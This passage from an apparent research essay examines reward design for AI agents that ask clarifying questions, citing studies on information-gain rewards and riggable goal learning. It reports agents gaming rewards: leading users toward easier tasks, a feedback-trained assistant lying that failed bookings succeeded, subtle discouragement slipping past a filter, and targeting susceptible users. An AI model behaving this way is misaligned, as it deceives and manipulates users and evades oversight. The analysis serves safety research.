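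Better models reduce the time spent redoing work, but they don't necessarily reduce review. Using the same figures, Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even if a model produced perfect work instantly, a professional who spent 109 minutes reviewing each task, instead of 404 minutes doing it, would be at most about 3.7 times as fast as before. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) suggests that review takes so long because someone checking an agent's analysis has to reconstruct the reasoning before judging whether it is sound, whereas someone who does the analysis gains that understanding along the way.

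Studies also find that people using agents do a great deal of this work. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers followed a coding agent's work live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed its code changes or explanations after 75% of its responses. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) talked about reviewing and correcting finished work more than any other kind of oversight.

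For *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task they had done with AI agents. Human intervention resolved 76.0% of the 588 difficulties, and the agents recovered from 23.0% on their own. The two most common kinds of help were supplying context or clarifying requirements, and diagnosing the problem or changing the method. Participants also reported substantial revisions to 56.5% of 627 main outputs. In about three-quarters of those cases, the AI made the revisions after a person gave feedback, so counting only people's own edits would miss most of these revisions. The figures rely on participants' memory and do not include the time they spent.

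In early 2025, an experiment by the research organization METR recorded the time 16 experienced developers spent on tasks where they were allowed to use AI and tasks where they were not. Willison quotes its findings that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their work after code review when AI was allowed, and 9.7 minutes when it was not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the tools were much weaker than current ones.

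A designer could use such measurements to penalize an agent for the user's time instead of the number of questions. But checking takes less time when the user checks less carefully, so the agent could get a higher reward by making its work look trustworthy. Lijo demonstrated the danger of less careful checking with an AI model that reviewed financial briefs. When the model was correctly told that 30% of the drafts contained an error, it let no errors through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it skipped checking altogether in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer was not a person, but an agent that reports failed work as complete could similarly lead its user to check less.

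Lijo therefore proposes measuring the time saved together with the increase in errors that reach the finished work. Dividing the first by the second gives a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / increase in the share of tasks with an error

In one experiment, management consultants who used GPT-4 with some guidance on prompting finished a difficult task 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245).

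Calculating this requires finding the errors the user missed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading a detailed log of an agent's steps overlooked small errors with serious effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The user's verdict is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check of the finished work, especially if the agent's reward depends on how quickly the user approves the work.

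## How can questions steer users toward easier tasks?

If a check compares finished work with the request as it stands at the end of the conversation, the agent can raise its score by getting the user to change the request instead of doing better work. A leading question makes this easy, because the user's reply becomes the record of what the user wanted.

### A higher score and a worse hotel

Suppose 70% of the people who ask an agent for a hotel need one within walking distance of the venue, and the other 30% would accept any hotel. Nearby rooms are scarce, so the agent succeeds with 40% of the first group and 95% of the second. If it asks "How far from the venue are you willing to stay?" and everyone answers accurately, it succeeds 56.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95).

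Now suppose the agent asks, "Hotels near the venue are a nightmare to find that week, so is anywhere in the city all right?" The share of people who say any hotel will do rises from 30% to 70%. The table compares success on the user's restated request with success on the original goal.

| User | Share of users | Success on the restated request | Success on the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to walk and says so | 30% | 40% | 40% |
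| Needs to walk but agrees to any hotel | 40% | 95% | 0% |
| Accepts any hotel | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| All users | 100% | 78.5% | 40.5% |

Measured success rises by 22 percentage points, but success on the original goal falls by 16. The 0% figure assumes that none of the hotels booked for the second group happens to be near the venue. Users would be no worse off overall only if at least 40% of those hotels were near it, which is the agent's success rate when it tries to find a nearby room.

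The agent also learns less from the leading question. Everyone who answers "any hotel" to the neutral question means it, but only 30 of every 70 people who give that answer to the leading question do. The earlier argument that a question can't lower the chance of success relies on the assumption that asking leaves the user's plans unchanged, which is false here.

Training could reinforce the leading wording even if the agent has no plan to steer users. Among users who need to walk, the leading question persuades 40 of every 70, which raises the agent's measured success rate with this group from 40% to about 71%. If GRPO compares four attempts with each wording, about three will succeed with the leading question and one or two with the neutral one, so training will make the leading question more likely.

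A turn penalty doesn't help, because both wordings count as one question. At 0.05 per question, the agent could even ask four extra questions to bring about the same shift without lowering its total reward. Penalties for user effort don't help either, since saying yes takes almost no effort.

The same faulty check can also discourage the agent from asking questions at all. Any hotel satisfies the words "Please book me a hotel," so an agent that never mentions distance would score 95% but meet the original goal of only 28.5% of users. The agent has an incentive to ask leading questions when it must settle the distance before booking.

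Designers can write down the user's goal before training and score the agent against it, as many experiments with simulated users do. Training on real users usually provides no such record. A language model that judges the finished conversation may treat the user's last stated wish as the goal.

### Goals that an agent can push

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) described this problem mathematically for agents that learn their goal while already trying to achieve it. In their running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who aims to be a banker can earn a reward of 10, while one who aims to be a doctor can earn only 1.

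Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer, which the child doesn't know | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Possibly the answer, but not the chance of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
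| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | The career | Riggable |

A way of learning a goal is riggable when the agent's actions can push the expected result toward one goal, and unriggable when they don't change the expected result. It is uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on facts the agent cannot change, so asking can reveal the goal but not alter it. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still be influenceable, as the second row of the table shows.

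Armstrong and colleagues define the expected result as an average of the possible reward functions, the rules that score each outcome. Write R_near for the rule that requires a nearby hotel and R_any for the rule that accepts any hotel. The two questions lead to these averages:

neutral question: 0.7 · R_near + 0.3 · R_any

leading question: 0.3 · R_near + 0.7 · R_any

Learning is unriggable when the agent's estimate before it asks equals the average of its possible estimates afterwards. The hotel agent's way of learning the goal is riggable because these two values differ. An agent that believes 30% of users would accept any hotel, but expects 70% to say they would, can predict that asking will shift the goal it learns.

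A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child pursues. The child still asks her, because banking then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while following the father's advice earns 1. Similarly, an agent might annoy users with a long, discouraging message about nearby hotels if the message made enough of them settle for something easier.

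Armstrong and colleagues also mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly. This reward gives the algorithm an incentive to tell the user the password. A leading question is similar because it supplies the answer that the agent is supposed to find out.

Making a process unriggable is not always enough. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

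A hotel agent could likewise change individual users' goals without changing the share of users with each goal. If a question made 20% of all users switch from "nearby" to "any hotel" and another 20% switch the other way, 30% would still say "any hotel". Measured success would stay at 56.5%, but success on the original goals would fall to 37.5%.

### Using the answer to a question the agent didn't ask

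Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. They illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. If the agent must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it must pursue what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a message does not change its goal.

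The designer first picks a default policy, then works out which goal the learning process would have produced under that policy in each possible world. The agent pursues that goal, and the process is uninfluenceable because the agent's actual actions play no part in defining it. In the hotel example, the default policy could be to ask the neutral question about distance. The goal would then be set by how the user would have answered that question, even if the agent asked a different one.

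The test of this idea uses a grid of twelve squares. The agent can collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to visit the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives the two careers equal weight.

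| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Visits neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Visits the father, who is closer, and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
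| Both the same, but unknown | Visits the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because only the mother's reply can make banking its official goal. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent would give it the harder goal. A riggable process can therefore lead an agent to ask pointless questions in some cases and no questions in others.

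The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers define the correct goal as the one that agent pursues. The experiment shows how rigging goes wrong, but it can't show that the mother is the right person to ask. Designers of a hotel agent must likewise decide which wording of the question counts as neutral.

The remedy is easy with a simulated user, because the training program can put the neutral question to a separate copy of the simulator and give the answer to the checker. With real people, the booking form could ask a fixed question before the agent says anything. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an uninfluenceable process requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Users who are free to change their minds in conversation can modify the goal in this way.

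### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A designer can look for the same problem by drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use such diagrams in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to work out which variables an agent has a reason to control. In one example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer may have a reason to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, but the decision does not affect illness.

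They call this reason a control incentive. A variable has one if, under every best policy, there is some situation in which a different decision would change the expected reward through its effect on that variable. They prove that a diagram allows a control incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward, so having no path rules the incentive out in every situation the diagram describes. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, since its size and direction depend on the numbers.

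For the hotel agent, the path is:

wording of the question → distance the user says is acceptable → reward

A designer can remove the incentive to steer by preventing the agent's questions from influencing what the user says, or by preventing the user's answers from changing how the agent is scored. The first is hard to do without giving the agent a fixed list of questions. The designer can do the second by scoring the booking against a goal recorded before the agent said anything. The agent's wording may still affect what the user says, but persuading someone to accept a distant hotel no longer earns a reward.

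Carey and colleagues propose a similar change for a program that chooses social media posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts can alter users' opinions, which then affect later clicks. Their proposal instead rewards the program for the clicks that a model would predict from users' original opinions.

This works only if the predictions don't contain the influence they are meant to exclude. If the prediction model was trained on people who had already seen a long series of posts, its predictions might include changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on people who each saw a single post. A hotel agent's designers would make the same mistake if they had a language model infer the user's "original" goal from the whole conversation, including the reply to a leading question, because the agent could still increase its reward by influencing that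 reply.

### Recommenders that make people easier to please

The best-developed experiments on this incentive involve recommender systems, which choose what people see next. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed in response to recommendations. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over ten steps concentrated the whole group of users around one of these tastes. A recommender that considered only the next step had a weaker effect of the same kind.

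To discourage this, the researchers added two terms to the reward. The first scored each chosen item by the user's initial tastes. The second scored it by the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers treated as an approximation of having no recommender. All three terms had equal weight.

| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the two added terms |
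|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained only for engagement scored highest when its choices were judged by users' current tastes, but slightly below zero when they were judged by users' initial tastes. This gap resembles the one between 78.5% and 40.5% in the hotel example. The added terms removed most of the gap and reduced engagement by about 30%.

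Those results depend on the designer knowing exactly how users' tastes change. The researchers also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from 7,500 past interaction sequences, and the added terms still worked. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders than for training them. It estimated that the engagement-only recommender in the table would score 1.28 when judged by users' initial tastes, but the true score was −0.08. A designer who relied on the model's estimates would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage.

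Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can lead a system to find and use such an opportunity, but not how often such opportunities exist for real users. The recommender also had many small chances to shift a person's tastes, while a booking agent may have only a few messages.

### Which version of the user should count?

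Scoring against the original goal assumes that the user's first wishes should take priority over later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems that can influence people's changing preferences. It finds that each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies five of them to hotels.

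| Preferences that score the booking | What this means for the hotel agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final | What the user wants when the conversation ends | Rewards any change that makes the task easier |
| Current at each step | How the user judges each message on receiving it | An early annoyance pays off if the user becomes easier to please |
| Initial | What the user wanted before the agent said anything | Ignores good reasons for a change of mind |
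| Natural | What the user would have wanted without the agent | Gives up on helping users reach better preferences than they would have reached alone |
| Every preference the user might come to have | No version of the user would rather have had no agent | May leave the agent with nothing it can do |

One of their examples shows why it is risky to score each step by the user's preferences at that step. A system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If the system will interact with Bob for more than two steps, it gets the highest total score by converting him.

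Training on human ratings usually comes closest to the first row, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models learn to flatter.

Scoring a system by users' initial preferences protects them less than it seems to. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the system's best policy is to keep him believing in them, even if he later begins to doubt them. This is called lock-in. Scoring by initial preferences can also reward changing a person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one, but he hates it once he does. The system still scores well because it is judged by his old ambition, even though he is unhappy at every step.

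Lock-in matters less for a hotel booking than for a career or a belief, because people have little time to change what they want during a ten-minute conversation. The user's original goal is therefore a reasonable standard for short, concrete tasks. It works less well for long projects, since people often learn what they want by seeing early results.

### A booking assistant that talked people out of booking

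Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, come closest to showing a conversational agent learning to steer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users. In one set of tasks, the user wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. After each round, training reinforced replies from the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged those from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

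Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned not to. It often lied that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In other conversations it acted as though it hadn't yet tried to book and asked the user for more information.

The remark about the weather is a leading question that could steer the user from a task the assistant cannot do to one it can, namely doing nothing. The request for more information is a needless question that hides a failure, much as Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits.

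The researchers then tried to remove the bad behaviour by using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard harmful conversations before training. This largely stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it instead learned to discourage people from booking. Many conversations with subtle discouragement got past the filter, even though its input included the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. A designer who checked only for false statements would have concluded that the filter worked.

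The error messages included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have contributed to the discouragement by making doubts about the plan a more natural reply. But that instruction was present throughout, so it doesn't explain why discouragement became more common when the filter removed the lies.

In separate conversations modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, a model learned to recognize and target those users while treating the rest normally. In one version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. If agents that steer users can also target the susceptible ones, an average over all users could hide a serious effect on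 those who are easiest to persuade.

These experiments rewarded good ratings rather than completed tasks, and the booking tasks were impossible. None of the studies described so far found that an agent trained to ask questions and rewarded for task success learned to steer users toward easier tasks. The hotel example is therefore a prediction based on the incentive. It is plausible because training has produced each part of the behaviour separately. Recommenders learned to make simulated users easier to satisfy, and a booking assistant learned to discourage requests it couldn't fulfil.

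A direct experiment would train two copies of an agent with the same simulated users. It would reward one copy for meeting the request as it stood at the end of the conversation, and the other for meeting the original goal. If the first copy asked more leading questions, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause. The simulated users would have to be about as persuadable as real users, since an agent cannot learn to steer users who never change their answers.

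### How much do assistants already shape people's goals?

Assistants help define tasks even when nobody has trained them to steer users. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used language models to break each goal into small requirements and trace who introduced or prompted each one. The assistants accounted for 11–26% of the contributions that shaped goals. They rarely set the overall aim but supplied a larger share of the detailed requirements.

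The researchers also examined 30 requirements that users stated after some influence from the assistant. In 60% of them, the user was reacting to a draft or other material the assistant had produced. Only 10% followed an attempt to direct the conversation, such as offering options or suggesting a next step. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewing only an agent's questions would miss much of its influence. For example, a hotel agent that shows three distant hotels first may lower a user's expectations without asking anything.

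In simulated collaborations, the assistants' share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the researchers encouraged the simulated users to be vague. Requiring the assistant to send a message before each tool call raised its share from 24.5% to 42.9%. Neither change involved a reward. Agents that ask questions are commonly trained on vague requests, so their training gives them many opportunities to define the task.

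More influence over the goal did not produce better work, as the number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. The assistants met 75.1% of the requirements they introduced and 62.7% of those from users. Most of the difference came from requirements that the assistants introduced and fulfilled in the same message. Excluding those, the assistants met 61.5% of their own requirements.

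Rewarding an agent for the share of requirements it meets can encourage it to add easy ones. Suppose a user states four requirements and the agent meets two, scoring 50%. If the agent then adds four requirements that it can fulfil immediately, its score rises to 75%, although it has met no more of the user's original requirements. Counting only requirements that existed before the agent spoke would prevent this.

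People may not notice such influence. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan trips with an assistant, then showed them an analysis of who had contributed what. Nine of the ten said it revealed something they hadn't noticed. One participant was happy with the plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The assistance was ordinary, and these results don't show that the assistant steered anyone toward easier tasks. But they suggest that a user's satisfaction with the final plan is weak evidence that it matches what they first wanted.

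### Advice that should change the user's mind

One objection to scoring against the original goal is that good advice can also change a user's goal. Suppose the user wants a room within ten minutes' walk for at most 180 euros, but every hotel that close costs at least 210. A helpful agent would explain this and ask whether the user would rather pay more or stay further away. If the checker applies the original limits, every booking scores 0, so the reward gives the agent no reason to mention the problem.

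The designer can solve this by recording how the user would handle such conflicts. For example, the record might say that the user would pay up to 220 euros to stay nearby, and would accept a twenty-minute tram ride only if no nearby room were available within that limit. An agent that explains the prices and books a nearby room for 210 euros succeeds, while one that persuades the user to accept a hotel forty minutes away fails. The goal is still uninfluenceable, because the agent controls neither the prices nor the recorded trade-offs. This takes more work than writing a single list of requirements, and the designer may not foresee every conflict.

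Real users don't come with such a record, so a designer also needs ways to recognize steering in a conversation. A good first step is to check whether the agent's statements are true. "Nearby hotels start at 210 euros" is a fact the user can check, while "nearby hotels are a nightmare to find" exaggerates the difficulty and gives the user nothing to compare.

An agent can steer a user with true statements by choosing when to make them. The weather in New York might have been bad, but the assistant had no reason to mention it until the booking failed. An adviser who cared about the weather would have mentioned it before trying to book, and would also have mentioned good weather to someone who was hesitating. A designer can check whether an agent raises a constraint as often when doing so makes its task harder as when it makes the task easier.

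It also matters whether the user can see what the agent is doing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They regard it as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since people who don't notice an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. The booking assistant's question about the weather was covert because the user didn't know that the booking had failed. If the assistant had instead asked, "The booking system is down, so would you like to wait or try another site?", the user might still have given up, but would have known why.

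Covert influence is difficult to measure because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, asking people whether a system influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes. It is also not always clearly harmful. They give the example of organ donation, where making registration the default greatly increases the number of donors, partly because changing a default takes effort. An agent that lists "Anywhere in the city" first and marks it as recommended relies on the same inertia, and can do so without saying anything false.

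A useful standard for a single question is whether the user would have made the same choice after hearing the relevant facts in neutral words. Designers can test this by comparing many users' answers to different wordings. The standard works well for the walking distance, because the user had a limit in mind before the conversation. It works less well for details the user had never considered, such as whether the room faces the street. The user's original goal didn't include those details, so a record of that goal can't show whether the agent steered the user, and the answer may depend on the wording however carefully the designer chooses it.

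## Can a question be rewarded for what it finds out?

A turn penalty reduces the agent's reward by the same amount whether a question settles the booking or changes nothing. Designers can instead reward the agent for each answer according to how much it improves the agent's belief about the right result. The hotel agent would then be rewarded for learning which nights the user needs, but not for learning that the user likes high floors if the floor doesn't affect the booking.

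### Measuring what an answer adds

The usual measure is information gain, which compares the probability the agent assigns to the right result before and after an answer. If P₀ is that probability at the start and Pₜ is its value after answer t, then:

gain from answer t = log₂ Pₜ − log₂ Pₜ₋₁

With logarithms to base 2, the agent earns 1 bit each time the probability doubles.

Suppose the agent considers four bookings equally likely, because the user may arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday and may or may not need to be near the venue. The right booking is a nearby room from Tuesday.

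| Question | Answer | Probability of the right booking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 25% | |
| "Which day do you arrive?" | Tuesday | 50% | 1 bit |
| "Do you need to be near the venue?" | Yes | 100% | 1 bit |
| "Did you say Tuesday?" | Yes | 100% | 0 |

This reward differs from the value of information, which measures the change in the chance of success. A question that raises that chance from 1% to 2% earns 1 bit, as does one that raises it from 50% to 100%, but only the second makes the booking much more likely to be right. On tasks with many unknown details, rewarding bits can help training because early questions earn a reward long before the agent is likely to succeed.

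### Why repeated questions earn no more

When the gains from a whole conversation are added up, the intermediate probabilities cancel:

total gain = log₂ Pₙ − log₂ P₀ ≤ −log₂ P₀

The limit holds because Pₙ cannot exceed 1. An agent that starts at 25% can earn at most 2 bits, however many questions it asks. It can't earn more by splitting one question into several, or by getting confused and then recovering. If a muddled exchange lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, the agent loses 1 bit, then earns that bit back when the probability returns to 50%.

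A flat bonus per question has no such limit. At 0.2 per question, an agent earns 0.4 for asking two questions and 6 for asking thirty, however little the user's answers add.

The limit on total gain doesn't account for the user's time, so a question that gains only a hundredth of a bit still adds to the reward. The limit holds only if the designer measures each gain from the belief held after the previous answer, counts losses in full, and adds up the gains without rescaling them. Both of the information-gain rewards described next violate at least the last condition, because GRPO and its variants rescale rewards within each group. This rescaling can penalize a question whose answer helped, if other questions in the group helped more.

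### A separate questioner for a tool-using agent

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) attached a small language model, the "clarifier", to a customer-service agent. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the customer one question or stays silent.

To score a question, a program computes how likely the model would be to write a short text stating the customer's true goal, given the conversation with and without the new question and its answer. The Information Gain Reward is the increase in the text's average log-probability per token when the question and answer are included. Staying silent leaves this probability unchanged, so it earns 0.

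In one example, a customer wants to exchange size 6 sneakers for size 10 and use a gift card. Asking her to confirm that she still wanted the exchange earned −0.05, because her "yes" added words but no information. Asking how she wanted to pay earned 0.65, meaning that each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average. Her reply gave the card number, but also the old pair's size, colour and material, which are in the goal text too. The payment question may therefore have earned part of its reward for information it didn't ask for.

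At first, the clarifier scored well by repeatedly asking vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", to which the cooperative simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The limit on total gain could not prevent this, because the questions did produce information. Deng and colleagues switched to a stricter simulated customer that answered such questions with "No, that's all."

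They trained the clarifier on retail cases, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the results with one small agent:

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's score for question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the final belief, without subtracting the earlier one | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
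| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The reward clearly reduced the number of questions. The improvement in success is less certain, because a gain of 3 percentage points on 50 airline tasks is between one and two tasks. There was also little room to improve, because the agent succeeded on only 20% of retail and 16% of airline tasks when the customer gave every detail at the start. Across five different agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task.

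Deng and colleagues take the fourth row as evidence that measuring the change in belief matters. But their training method compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the earlier belief is the same for all, so subtracting it cannot change which question scores best. The difference may come from how the two versions score silence, or from chance.

The reward also does not depend on whether an answer arrives in time to be useful. In one airline case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The clarifier asked whether that limit applied to the upgrade alone or to the total cost, but the agent had already made the upgrade without the customer's confirmation.

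### A bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous

An agent rewarded for information gain learns little about when to ask if none of its attempts contains a question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) therefore adds a separate bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a language model to answer questions about financial tables and other texts. In one example, a user asked, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", learned nothing and gave the wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

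The reward has three parts. The agent earns up to 1 for the final answer, depending on how closely its words match the correct one. It earns 0.3 times the information gain from each of the user's replies. At the end, it also receives a bonus or penalty that depends on whether people had labelled the request ambiguous:

| Request | Agent asks at least once | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
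| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent can receive this bonus only once, so asking a second question doesn't increase it. GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so only the difference within each row matters. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request scores 0.6 lower than asking, which is twice the 0.3 penalty for asking about a clear request rather than staying silent.

CIGAsk measures gain by comparing the conversation so far with a version that leaves out the user's latest reply. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer from each version. Both versions keep the agent's question. They also keep any answer the agent itself writes after the question, so that answer earns nothing.

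This comparison weakens the limit on total gain. Suppose the model gives the right figure a 50% chance and the agent asks, "You mean 2018, don't you?" The question might lower that chance to 20%, and the reply "No, 2019" might then raise it to 100%. The agent would get credit for the rise from 20%, although the whole exchange only raised the chance from 50%. Li and colleagues also cap losses at 0.5 and gains at 2 (in natural logarithms), so an agent could earn a net reward from a large loss followed by an equal recovery. They report neither behaviour, and the agent could ask at most three questions per conversation.

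They tested the parts of the reward by removing them one at a time. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 questions about financial tables.

| Reward | Answer score | Answer score when it asked | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
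| Without information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mainly affected how often the agent asked questions, while information gain made the questions more useful. When a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model was trained without information gain, the answers it gave after asking a question scored close to zero.

The agent's questions failed about twice as often without the bonus. It often asked a question and then supplied a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user. In other cases it restated the request as a statement, which gave the user nothing to answer. Neither failure can yield much information gain, but without the bonus the agent had less reason to learn to ask properly.

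The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score fell to about 0.70, lower than with no bonus.

Only 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so an agent with the rates in the first row would ask mostly needless questions. In every 100 requests, it would ask for clarification on 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. The same method did much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

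Measuring gain with a frozen copy also helped. When the model being trained scored its own conversations instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues think this is because the scores shift as the model changes. But Deng and colleagues also let the clarifier score itself, and their reward rose steadily during training, so a changing scorer does not always cause problems.

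### Rewarding relevant questions that users can answer

Belief about the right result is hard to measure when the result is a large piece of software. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead reward questions for two qualities that make an answer likely to help. A question is relevant if it asks for information that affects success, and answerable if the user can plausibly supply that information. They used these rewards to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions a user about a software fault before a separate agent tries to fix it.

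To find out which information matters, they removed different kinds of detail from reports of software faults and ran a coding agent on 700 of the reduced reports. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with full reports to 23.7% with reduced ones. They then estimated how strongly each kind of detail predicted success. Error messages and other signs of what went wrong received the highest weight, 0.34, while descriptions of the expected behaviour received 0.105. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

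A question counts as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. A request for the stack trace (the program's record of where it failed) could pass this test, but a question about the internal order in which software components run probably would not.

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, which a language model assigns to each set of questions:

| Score | What lowers it |
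|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Asking for something the report already states |
| Diversity | Asking similar questions twice, or questions that would fit any report |
| Answerability | Asking for something the full report doesn't contain |
| Relevance | Asking about details that seldom affect success |

The scores apply in this order, and a set of questions that does badly on one earns nothing for the later ones. Otherwise, an agent could score well on answerability by asking for facts it already has. For example, if a report said that a build failed with exit code 1, the agent might ask, "What exit code does the build return?"

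Each score is an average or a share rather than a sum, so adding a question raises the score only if it is better than the average of the others. This also keeps an agent from collecting more reward simply by asking more questions. The drawback is that an agent that asks one excellent question can lower its score by adding a useful but weaker one.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the models on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user. They allowed only one round of questions.

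| Questions from | Faults fixed | Average number of questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI trained without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI trained without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | |

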